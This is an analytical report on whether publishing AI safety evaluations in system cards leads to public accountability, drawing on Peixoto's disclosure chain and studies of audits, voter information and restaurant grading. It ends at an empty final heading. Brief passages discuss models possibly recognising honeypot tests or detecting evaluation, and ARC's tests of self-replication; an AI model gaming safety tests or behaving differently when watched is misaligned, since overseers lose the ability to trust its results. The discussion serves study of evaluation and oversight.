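# From published AI safety tests to public accountability: which steps of Peixoto's chain occur

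## Peixoto's four steps from disclosure to accountability

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and publish many of the results. Legislators and researchers have supported publication partly because they expect it to make the companies accountable, meaning that outsiders will learn what the tests found and a company that handles a bad result carelessly will face consequences. Publication achieves this only if people find the results, understand them and object to something in them, and the company, or somebody with power over it, then acts.

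Political scientists first described this sequence for governments. Tiago Peixoto (2013) gives a compact version in *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and Accountability*, an article about governments that put their data online. Most of it also applies to AI companies, but the last step needs more adaptation.

### The argument about open data

Peixoto was replying to Harlan Yu and David Robinson's *The New Ambiguity of "Open Government"* (2012). Yu and Robinson complained that "open government data" can mean either politically important disclosures or any government data that other people can easily reuse. For example, Budapest and Szeged publish transit timetables in a format that Google Maps can read, which helps passengers but does nothing about the Hungarian government's lack of accountability. They worried that governments could take credit for accountability just by delivering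 the technology. They proposed judging a disclosure on two separate scales, one for how easily others can adapt the data and one for whether it mainly serves accountability or better services.

Peixoto agrees with this and thinks it stops too early. Suppose a government publishes exactly the politically important data that Yu and Robinson want, in a perfect format. Accountability may still be far off. Transparency, as he uses the word, is an act of disclosure, and a government can perform it alone; it remains transparent even if nobody ever opens the file. Accountability takes two parties, a principal (here the citizens) and an agent (the officials who act on their behalf), and the principal has to hold the agent to account. So he sets out a minimal chain of events:

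1. The government discloses information.
2. That information gets to the people it is meant for.
3. Those people can make sense of it, and they react.
4. Officials respond to that reaction, or the public sanctions them through institutional means.

Transparency covers only the first of these steps, which is why Peixoto says it makes up "no more than one fourth of the process". The fraction is a count of steps. The article does not weigh them against each other, so transparency could be most of the difficulty or almost none of it.

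He argues that the later steps require two conditions. The publicity condition is that disclosed information must reach and resonate with its intended audience. Most citizens cannot do much with a raw data file, so they depend on what he calls techno-mediators, people with the skills and equipment to turn data into forms such as maps and summaries, and on a free press to spread the results. The political agency condition is that people must have some means to reward or sanction those who hold power. Elections are the obvious means, but he insists that they are not enough. He also wants institutions through which citizens take part in decisions between elections, such as citizen juries and participatory budgeting, and calls open data "toothless" without them.

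To see how often the conditions hold, Peixoto listed the countries whose national governments had launched open data sites and looked up their ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political freedom. Only 57% had a free press, and 70% counted as free on civil liberties and political rights. This is a rough test, because a free press may still ignore a dataset and he did not examine what the sites contained. The United States passed on both measures, so the minimal conditions are in place for American AI developers, but it is still an open question whether anyone makes use of them.

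### Where the two conditions come from

Peixoto took both conditions from the political scientists Catharina Lindstedt and Daniel Naurin, and renamed the second, which they had called accountability. In *Transparency and Corruption* (2005), an early version of the work he cites, they distinguish three things that people tend to confuse. Information is transparent if it is available to anyone willing and able to look for it. It has publicity once a broader audience has received it and taken it in. Accountability also requires that the person responsible for misconduct be penalized in some way.

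Their model starts from an official who is thinking about a bribe. The official takes it if

B > P × C

where B is the benefit of the bribe, P the probability of being held accountable and C the cost if that happens. Take a bribe worth 10,000 and a penalty worth 100,000 (both figures invented). The official is deterred only if P exceeds 10%. Opening the records changes nothing in this calculation unless it raises P, and Lindstedt and Naurin argue that it raises P only through a further pair of dependencies. The probability of publicity depends on how transparent the institution is and on how well the public can process what it finds, for which they use the level of education as a stand-in. The probability of accountability then depends on the probability of publicity together with the formal institutions for imposing sanctions. In their data from 107 countries, press freedom went with markedly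 less corruption only where these other things were present too.

Two details of the model matter for AI. First, officials respond to the exposure they expect. If the model is right, transparency can prevent misconduct without any scandal occurring, and an observer who counts scandals and punishments will miss this effect. Second, Lindstedt and Naurin allow that the embarrassment of exposure is sometimes a sufficient sanction, but add that some actors do not care what the public thinks.

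Peixoto puts understanding in step three, with reacting, whereas Lindstedt and Naurin put it under publicity. The definition from Naurin that Peixoto quotes in a footnote also requires information to "reach and be taken in". Putting understanding under publicity is more useful for technical documents, because someone who misreads a report on an AI model is no better informed than someone who never heard of it. Reaction is a separate step, because a person can understand a finding and not react to it. The steps for AI are therefore disclosure, reach and comprehension (as one step), public reaction, and response.

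### What AI developers test and publish

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves dangerously, or has working safeguards. Developers publish the results in a system card (or model card), a document about one model. They also publish a safety framework, a policy on which test results require which safeguards.

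Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes how test results led to a decision about safeguards. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets one threshold for models that can help make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. After testing, Anthropic decided to treat Opus 5.5 as past the lower threshold but short of the higher one, because the model's weaknesses limited how far it could replace scarce human experts. It therefore released the model with the expanded biological safeguards it had already put on two earlier models.

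The same summary also reports a less favorable result. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Readers need to know about the low refusal rate, but it is misleading without the note about safeguards. The summary also announces gains in coding and scientific reasoning, so it contains both of the kinds of disclosure that Yu and Robinson distinguish.

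Third-party evaluators, such as government institutes, universities and nonprofits, do some of the testing. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a news report for the American broadcaster NPR, Huo (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as expanding their work with these evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that the results of outside audits most often appeared in developers' system cards and related publications.

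### Why researchers expected publication to help

The case for all this predates most of the documents. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and nonprofits asked developers to test whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it was inclined to. Such testing was then at an early stage. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested whether the models could spread copies of themselves and acquire resources.

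Shevlane and colleagues thought that developers should also report results to outsiders. They considered it vital for accountability that developers tell one another and regulators about worrying results. Before releasing a model, developers should share their risk assessment and their reasons for thinking the release safe, so that auditors, researchers or the public could criticise it. They should also write up results to stimulate research by other scientists, as early findings of gender and racial bias had done for fairness, and give demonstrations to policymakers and the public, perhaps as videos. Shevlane and colleagues wanted some of the tests themselves to be "legible", meaning that a person with little technical understanding could see the risk.

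Of the steps in Peixoto's chain, Shevlane and colleagues planned carefully for disclosure and reasonably well for reach and comprehension. For the response, they relied on regulation that did not exist yet. Regulators could "in future" keep lists of banned training methods, and in a mature system a risky training run might need outside approval. Shevlane and colleagues also warned that publishing results could encourage weapons programmes or tip off competitors, and that good scores could lead people to trust a dangerous model. A developer may therefore sometimes be right to withhold a result.

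The expectation reached legislators in a plainer form. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group the state's governor convened, reasoned that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to notice harms from technology, so policy should often favour transparency toward the public as the best way to advance accountability. A California Assembly committee then described SB 53, the bill that became the state's frontier AI transparency law, as relying on transparency as "the means of ensuring safety and accountability". On this view, step one leads to the other three, so Peixoto's objection to Yu and Robinson applies almost word for word.

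### What changes when a company discloses

In Peixoto's model, citizens are the principal and officials are their agents. The public does not elect an AI company's managers and cannot vote them out, and most of the people whom a dangerous model might harm are neither customers nor shareholders of the company. Voters therefore have to exercise political agency indirectly, by pressing officials who can press the company. Elections are decided on many issues at once, so a voter who is angry about one system card can do little about it by voting.

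So step four covers two kinds of response. The developer may retrain the model, add a safeguard, restrict access or delay a release, or a public authority may open an inquiry, make a rule, issue an order or file a lawsuit. Either can happen without the other. A company might repair a flaw within days because researchers embarrassed it, before any official has noticed, and a legislature might pass a law with a particular finding in mind while the model in question stays in use unchanged. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, also counts company responses separately from uptake in policy.

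A voluntary repair that follows public criticism counts as accountability under Peixoto's fourth step, which is complete when those in power respond or suffer a sanction. It may not count for Lindstedt and Naurin, who require that those in power suffer some loss, because a company that fixes its product and keeps selling it may lose very little. Responses and sanctions therefore need separate counts. A sanction is a negative consequence that someone imposes on the developer, such as a penalty, a binding order or the loss of a permission. An inquiry or an undecided lawsuit is not yet a sanction.

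The inequality about bribes also applies to companies if its terms are redefined. B becomes what a developer gains by releasing a model despite a worrying result, and P × C becomes the expected cost of being called to account for doing so. Bad publicity can add to C directly, without any official being involved, if customers or staff leave. This cost will vary between companies, and may be close to zero for a firm whose customers care mostly about price and performance.

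The timing also differs. Shevlane and colleagues imagined outsiders criticising a risk assessment before release, when criticism could still change the decision. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 reports a decision the company has already made and the safeguards it has chosen. Objections come too late to stop the release, but they can still lead the company to add a safeguard, withdraw the model, or do better with the next one.

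### The chain as a product of probabilities

Lindstedt and Naurin already treat publicity and accountability as probabilities, and it takes only a small step to write the whole chain that way. Let D be the event that a developer publishes a given worrying finding, U that the intended audience receives and understands it, R that members of the audience react, and G that the government responds to the reaction. Then

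P(D and U and R and G) = P(D) × P(U | D) × P(R | D, U) × P(G | D, U, R)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the probability that the audience understands a finding given that the developer has published it. Replacing the last factor with another gives the probability that the developer responds.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose developers publish 90% of their worrying findings, half of the published ones reach and inform their audience, 40% of those provoke a reaction, and the government responds to one reaction in ten. Then

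0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.018

or 1.8%. Out of 1,000 findings, developers publish 900, the audience takes in 450, people react to 180, and the government responds to 18. None of the steps looks hopeless by itself, except perhaps the last, and yet the chain as a whole almost never completes.

The arithmetic also shows which step is most worth improving. If developers published everything, the result would rise only from 1.8% to 2%. If the government responded to two reactions in ten, the result would double to 3.6%. A law that perfects disclosure can do very little when disclosure is already the step most likely to occur. But if developers published only one finding in twenty, disclosure would be the place to start. The fraction of a quarter can't be used to choose which step to improve, because it treats the steps as equal.

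Each factor must be conditional on the steps before it. If one finding in ten is alarming, and everyone hears about and objects to those findings but none of the others, then reach and reaction are each 10%. Multiplying them gives 1%, but the right answer is 10%, because people object to the same findings they hear about. Multiplying an overall rate of press coverage from one study by an overall rate of public objection from another can therefore give the wrong answer.

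### Officials who do not wait for the public

A worse problem is that the product describes only one route to accountability. In Peixoto's chain, officials are the ones under scrutiny, so they have little reason to act until the public pressures them. When a company is under scrutiny, officials are part of the audience. They can read a system card the day it comes out and act on it without any public complaint.

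Some arrangements rely on this. In *California SB 53*, the California Legislature (2025) said one purpose of reporting is to let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities appear. *Trust but Verify*, a study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as relying on companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify it. Officials can also be the only audience. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared developers' policies and found that Google DeepMind aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a material risk to public safety, but did not commit to publishing its evaluation results.

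In the invented figures, developers published 900 findings and people reacted to 180 of them, leaving 720 with no public reaction. If officials read those 720 anyway and acted on 5%, they would add 36 responses, for a total of 54 out of 1,000, or 5.4%, compared with 1.8% through the chain alone. Someone who looked only at the chain would miss two-thirds of the official responses to published tests, and might conclude that publication had failed when it had mostly worked by another route. Whether that route amounts to accountability to the public is debatable, since the public played no part in it. The chain also leaves out developers who tighten a safeguard because they expect exposure, for the reason Lindstedt and Naurin's model gives.

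### What counts as evidence that a step occurred

The numbers above are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. What exists is a scattered public record of news stories, letters, hearings, lawsuits and company announcements, much of it concerned with AI in general. A government that opens an inquiry the week after a system card appears may be responding to the card. It may equally be responding to an accident, a private warning from an employee, or months of accumulated worry. The evidence for any step in the chain falls into one of three grades:

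- The step is documented with attribution. A public record shows that it happened and ties it to a published evaluation, as when a legislator's letter quotes a system card or a company names the finding that a new safeguard addresses.
- The step is documented without attribution. It certainly happened, but nothing on the record connects it to a published evaluation.
- The step is not publicly documented.

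The first grade is modeled on the rule that the Belfer Center researchers apply to companies' responses to findings by third-party evaluators. They count a response only if it is a specific mitigation, such as a model change or an access restriction, which the company has publicly documented "with explicit attribution". The same rule works for a developer's own published tests, and for the earlier steps too. For example, a newspaper article that cites a system card is attributed evidence of reach, though it doesn't show how many readers understood it.

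The rule can overstate or understate the influence of a disclosure. A politician who has wanted a bill for years may cite a system card because it is available, which makes the card look more influential than it was. A developer may fix a problem quietly, perhaps on its lawyers' advice, and the case then falls in the third grade even though the developer did what its critics wanted. "Not publicly documented" therefore does not mean that nothing happened. Timing alone does not put a case in the first grade. If an incident, a leak and a system card all precede an official inquiry, and the officials mention only the incident, the inquiry is evidence about the effects of incidents, not of leaks or system cards.

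## What published information has achieved in elections and consumer markets

In elections and consumer markets, researchers have traced published information to its consequences. In the best studies, a lottery decided who got the information, or when, so little else could explain a later difference between the groups. This is much stronger evidence that the information caused the outcome than a quotation in a legislator's letter.

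### Brazil's audited mayors

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began picking municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It held the draw together with the national lotteries and invited journalists and political parties to watch. For each municipality, 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days checking accounts and inspecting building works. Their office sent the full report to prosecutors and the local legislature, posted a summary online and gave it to the media.

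*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compares municipalities audited before the October 2004 municipal elections with those audited afterward. Among those whose mayor could run for re-election, 205 were audited before the vote and 168 after it. Because chance decided which municipalities were audited first, the later group shows how similar mayors fared when voters had no audit report. Ferraz and Finan then counted the violations in each report, meaning cases of rigged procurement, diverted funds or inflated invoices. In São Francisco do Conde, for example, the municipality paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million, and the contractor gave the mayor's family an apartment.

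On average, the re-election rate was 3.6 percentage points lower where the report came out before the vote, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this average combines two opposite effects. Voters seem to have assumed that their mayor had committed about one violation, so a clean report was better than they expected and a bad one was worse. Where the report came out before the vote, about 53% of mayors with no violations were re-elected, compared with about 20% of those with three. Where it came out after the vote, the rate was near 40% almost regardless of what the auditors later found.

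In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, publication cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points with two violations and by almost 14 with three. This estimate excludes eleven municipalities with more than five violations. Including them makes a straight-line estimate statistically insignificant, though a curved one remains significant. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

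The effect of publication depended heavily on local radio. Only 27% of the municipalities had their own AM station. For mayors with three reported violations, publication cut the chance of re-election by 16.1 percentage points in places with one station and by 3.7 points in places with none. A clean report raised a mayor's chances by 17 points where a local station could broadcast it. The 16.1-point and 17-point estimates are both on the edge of statistical significance. Radio stations were also not randomly assigned, so towns with a station may differ in other ways that affect re-election. The radio result remained when Ferraz and Finan accounted for several such differences, including income, literacy and political competition.

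Rival candidates spread the findings too. In the small city of Viçosa, according to a newspaper that Ferraz and Finan quote, the challenger handed out pamphlets and showed the audit report on a large screen downtown, then beat the mayor by 200 votes. Ferraz and Finan have no direct evidence that voters in general learned of the reports. They infer it from shifts in the vote, which were largest in places with a radio station. If they are right, every step of Peixoto's chain occurred, and the sanction was loss of office.

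### Telling voters directly

If a report matters more when more people hear of it, giving facts directly to voters should have a strong effect. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this in Metaketa I, a set of coordinated field experiments. The researchers planned seven experiments and completed six: two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. In the two months before an election, they gave randomly chosen voters a flyer, text message or video about how their politician or party had performed compared with others. The information covered legislators' work in Benin and irregular municipal spending in Brazil. The teams fixed their hypotheses and pooled analysis in advance and promised to publish whatever they found, so there is little reason to suspect that they hid unfavorable results.

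The pooled effect was close to zero. Voters who received good news became 0.62 percentage points more likely to support the incumbent (95% confidence interval −1.95 to 3.19). Those who received bad news became 0.36 points more likely to do so (−2.80 to 3.51), although bad news was expected to reduce support. Voters did have something to learn, because their prior beliefs had almost no correlation (0.05) with the politicians' actual records. Dunning and colleagues reran the analysis in 18,886 ways, and bad news had a significant effect on votes in only 0.6% of them.

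The teams also measured what happened between the message and the vote, so they could see roughly where the chain broke. The information existed and the teams delivered it. How well voters understood it varied a lot between experiments. Most importantly, it did not noticeably change what voters thought of the politician's honesty or effort, so it gave them no new reason to vote differently.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Ferraz and Finan's main measure is the chance of winning, which can change a lot when a few votes change hands. They also found that each further violation reduced a mayor's winning margin by 3.4 points, which is 1.7% of the vote in a two-candidate race. The pooled Metaketa experiments could reliably detect only shifts of about 5% of voters or more, so they could have missed an effect as small as the one in Brazil. Low sensitivity may not fully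 explain their results, though, because Dunning and colleagues also found no sign that opinions had changed.

How the information was delivered may explain more. The Metaketa teams informed voters one at a time and in private. A radio host informs a whole town at once, so listeners know that their neighbours have heard it too, and the mayor's opponents can repeat it until election day. The experiment in Brazil gives some support to this explanation. The team there told voters individually whether auditors had rejected their mayor's accounts, which is close to what the federal audits had publicised, and this had no significant effect on votes. Three of the teams also presented their information in public. Across the three, good news had a large effect and bad news had none, and most of the effect came from a single experiment. This is weak evidence that publicity matters, and it does not show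 that publicity helps voters punish politicians.

### What a free press needs around it

Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence than a lottery, but they can show how the parts of the chain depend on each other. Lindstedt and Naurin used press freedom to represent transparency and rated countries from 0 to 10 on press freedom, on free and fair elections, on education and on corruption. In their 2005 analysis, one more point of press freedom changes a country's corruption score by about

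0.15 − 0.08 × E

where E is the score for free and fair elections. In a country without such elections the formula gives 0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a country with the top score, each point of press freedom goes with 0.65 points less corruption. The benefit becomes statistically clear only once E is above about 6. Education works in a similar way, with a clear benefit from a score of about 4 upward. When Lindstedt and Naurin put both conditions into one model, the role of education held and that of elections weakened. They concluded that publicity, for which education is their stand-in, matters more than the formal machinery for sanctions.

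The economists Aymo Brunetti and Beatrice Weder calculated that if Nigeria's press became as free as Norway's, corruption in Nigeria would fall to Belgium's level. When Lindstedt and Naurin took Nigeria's weak elections into account, they predicted that it would fall only to Albania's level, with a margin of error so wide that Nigeria might not improve at all.

The corruption scores come from surveys of perceptions, and a snapshot of many countries cannot prove causation. Lindstedt and Naurin also could not explain why education seemed to raise corruption overall even while it made press freedom more effective. Still, a later analysis of 170 countries, *The Impact of Democracy and Press Freedom on Corruption*, also found that elections restrain corruption only where the press is free enough. Schnell (2023), in *To Know Is To Act?*, reviewed research from several disciplines and found that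 citizens react to news of corruption even in countries with weak institutions. Weak institutions may therefore prevent objections from having consequences more than they prevent people from objecting.

### Grades in restaurant windows

Companies answer to customers more often than to voters, and the best-known test of disclosure by companies concerns restaurant hygiene. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurants to display in their windows, showing their latest hygiene inspection grade. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose, demand began to depend on hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses. Customers moving from dirty restaurants to clean ones could not fully account for the improvement in health, so Jin and Leslie concluded that the restaurants themselves had become cleaner.

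Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader challenged the hospital result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the cards, so hospital cases were likely to fall afterwards anyway. They ran the same comparison on other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit.

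The rise in inspection scores is also weaker evidence than it looks, because inspectors may mark more generously when they know that one more lost point would deprive a restaurant of its A. The most secure finding is still that customers paid attention. Kang, in *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception*, saw something similar in New York, where diners gave restaurants with an A higher ratings for food, service and even decor. These ratings were more strongly associated with the letter than with the inspection score behind it, although Kang had doubts about what the scores reflect. A clean kitchen doesn't improve the decor, so either well-run restaurants do everything better or the letter affects diners' opinion of the whole restaurant.

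Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that posted grades significantly improved hygiene, even though restaurants already had a reason to stay clean because a bad reputation loses them customers. Belonging to a chain strengthens that incentive, for example, although franchised branches tend to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

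It also matters whether the grade is compulsory. Maricopa County in Arizona made its grade cards voluntary in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose them, but among the restaurants with an A, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were showing confidence by not disclosing, which economists call countersignalling. A customer who finds no grade therefore can't tell whether the kitchen is very clean or very dirty.

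### When disclosure changes what a firm does

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil worked out a general account of such cases in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a book on policies that make companies and public bodies publish information. They describe an "action cycle" between the people who use the information and the organisation that discloses it. Kosack and Fung (2014), in *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, later applied the idea to public services such as schools and clinics. In a summary by GSDRC, a research centre on governance and development, the chain for services runs like this:

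1. Users receive information.
2. They act on it, for instance by switching to another provider.
3. The provider sees that these actions matter to it.
4. The provider responds constructively.

Consumer disclosure differs from Peixoto's chain in that nobody has to protest. Users only have to choose differently, and the information has to fit into a choice they already make. Diners already choose between restaurants, and reading a hygiene card in the window takes a second. A hygiene report in a county archive might contain far more information, but hardly any diners would go there to read it.

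The provider also has to notice the change and understand why it happened. A restaurant owner who gets a B and loses a fifth of their customers will probably make the connection, but if a rival opened across the street in the same week, the owner may cut prices instead of cleaning the kitchen. An owner who does notice may still not care, perhaps because most customers are tourists who will never return.

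Kosack and Fung reviewed 16 experiments with information about public services and found some large successes and some cases of no apparent effect. In one Ugandan success, researchers gave communities score cards that compared local health services with those elsewhere and with government standards, and the communities used them to draw up plans for improvement. A year later, the health workers were performing better and residents were monitoring them more closely. Because the residents had also made plans and monitored the workers, the improvement can't be attributed to the information alone.

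According to GSDRC's summary of the review, information worked where people could choose between services, or where they had no choice but officials were willing to act for them. Results were mixed where providers had little competition and did not respond to pressure. The World Bank uses the term "short route to accountability" for direct dealings between users and a provider, such as switching to a competitor. On the long route, people put pressure on politicians, who then put pressure on the provider. Restaurant grades work by the short route, which has fewer steps that can fail.

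### What the successes have in common

Both the Brazilian audits and the restaurant grades gave people a result they could grasp quickly. A diner reads one letter, and a Brazilian voter could hear on the radio what the auditors had found. Government inspectors, who did not work for the mayor or the restaurant, made the judgement. People could use it in a decision they were about to make anyway, and that decision could remove a mayor from office or lose a restaurant customers. The information did not have to be recent in Brazil, where reports from just before the election had no greater effect than earlier ones.

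However, published information can fail even with a simple measure, an independent source, a decision close at hand and a usable penalty. The Metaketa experiments had all four. Voters got short messages, based on audits, official records or outside assessments, within two months of an election in which they could vote against the incumbent, but the messages made no detectable difference. The four conditions therefore seem necessary but not sufficient, and with so few clear successes, even calling them necessary is partly a judgement.

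A fifth condition may be that the information surprises people. Brazilian voters punished mayors who turned out to be worse than expected, but a report that only confirmed their suspicions had little effect. Dunning and colleagues expected messages to matter more the further they departed from what voters already believed, but they did not find this pattern.

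## Disclosure: what AI developers publish about safety tests

An AI company chooses its safety tests, runs most of them, writes up the results and decides when to publish, whereas the mayors in Brazil had no say in their audits. The first step of Peixoto's chain therefore depends largely on the company that is supposed to be held to account in the later steps.

### From the test to the system card

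*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified who carried out each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that 68% were internal. Outside evaluators carried out the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some developers help fund the evaluators who test their models. The count excludes any evaluations that developers chose not to cite.

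Outside evaluators usually work on the developer's terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get only "black-box" access: they can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning, but cannot examine its internal workings. They also tend to get little technical information, and days rather than weeks to do the work. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with so little time can easily miss an ability that a determined user would find in a few months, and the card will then accurately report that they did not find it.

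The version of the model tested also matters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A reassuring result for Fable may therefore not apply to Mythos, nor an alarming result for Mythos to the version the public can use.

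The developer writes the card, including the parts about other people's findings. In April 2026 Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview that described findings by Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. The next day Anthropic corrected the description to match the latest version of Eleos's report. It also removed a quotation wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview, which had come from another model. These look like hurried mistakes, and Anthropic listed them openly. But a reader of the first version could not have known from the card that its account of Eleos's work was out of date.

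*Frontier AI Auditing* describes a more serious form of this problem, in which outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a developer has softened or withheld a negative finding. Contracts between developers and evaluators are seldom public either, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information.

Selective reporting need not involve a false statement. Suppose that a test is noisy and gives a reassuring result half the time (an invented figure). A developer who runs it five times and reports one run has a

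1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97

or 97% chance of having at least one reassuring result to report. Nobody has shown that developers do this with safety tests. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders with lasting access to the same model could repeat the tests, which would make such cherry-picking harder.

Cards now tend to appear at about the time of release, though Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its card. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card included a section on a report by METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team. Developers also edit cards after publication. Two days after publishing the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected its description of one result and credited an outside group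 with contributing to one of the biology tests.

The risks that Shevlane and colleagues warned of justify some omissions, and details of how testers got past a safeguard could also help an attacker. Readers can't tell these omissions from ones that spare the company embarrassment unless the developer marks each omission and gives the reason.

### A closer look at one card

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later, so it shows both what a card offers and what a first version can lack. In a short overview of the results, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely to difficult requests than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some came from real use of OpenAI's products, and others from red-teamers, people who deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. OpenAI adds that Astra did not achieve this by refusing harmless requests more often.

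Anyone with access to Astra can check some of this by sending it difficult requests, and anyone can compare the overview with the full card to see whether the overview omits bad news. Repeating OpenAI's own test would require the same requests, which OpenAI has good reason not to publish because its users typed them in private.

The comparison also depends on how OpenAI picked the requests. If two equally safe models each mishandle 10% of requests at random, and the test consists only of requests that the older model mishandled, the older model scores zero and the newer one scores about 90%. A developer who wants a hard test has a reason to collect requests this way, without any intention to mislead. Readers need to know the selection rule before drawing much from the difference in scores.

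OpenAI's revision concerned Astra's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The revision clarified which tests OpenAI's staff had built after training the model, and how one of them, a honeypot test, related to that training. A honeypot test gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. If the model has practised on similar situations in training, passing may show only that it has learned to recognise them. OpenAI also expanded on the limits of its results, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh that absence against the failures that remained, the limits of its monitoring, and evidence about whether the model had detected that it was being tested.

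Information about how the honeypot test related to Astra's training is useful, and it makes the results less reassuring. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out from test scores alone, and only OpenAI could supply it. People who read the card in its first six days had a less complete account.

### What the scoring studies measured

Developers often leave out this kind of detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. The companies generally published tests of their main models' abilities and risks, but they often explained the methods too briefly for an outsider to repeat the tests. Only some let third parties test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions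 may do well on them without doing well on anything else.

The index's headline figure, the average score, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. The fall overstates how much companies changed, because Wan and colleagues replaced many indicators, raised the standard for others, and added four companies that scored poorly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four the average is about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Some of the rest reflects companies disclosing less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon each lost six points or fewer.

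Most of the 100 indicators cover subjects other than safety tests, such as training data, energy use, and who uses the model. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. The fall in the average is therefore poor evidence that companies have become less open about testing. Their reduced cooperation with the index is a better reason for concern. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own transparency reports, down from 74% the year before.

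In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to report publicly on their models' abilities, limitations and safety evaluations. An earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), split the commitments into 30 indicators and scored 16 companies on them. A company received a one if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a zero otherwise. A zero could therefore mean that the company had not acted or that it had not published evidence of acting. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

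Wang and colleagues gave a zero where they did not find enough public evidence. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Some may have excellent security they prefer not to describe, and a few of the signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, are not mainly model developers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, all scored at least 60%. The data end in December 2024, before any of the models discussed above. Wang and colleagues' main criticism is that the White House created no way to check whether companies kept their promises, and it still applies to promises of this kind.

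*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, completed in December 2025 by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the commitments in 12 developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for transparency about evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it committed to giving summaries to the public, its staff and government bodies. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. OpenAI had promised to publish the factors behind its decisions for major releases, but not to alert anyone outside the company if a model reached its most dangerous category.

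All 12 developers scored 0% on one criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The criterion measures written promises, so a developer that never interferes with its evaluators would still score zero if it hadn't promised this. In practice, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR confidential information for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) and let it publish without their approval. But a developer that has made no promise could still restrict what evaluators publish when the findings are worse.

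### What the law makes public

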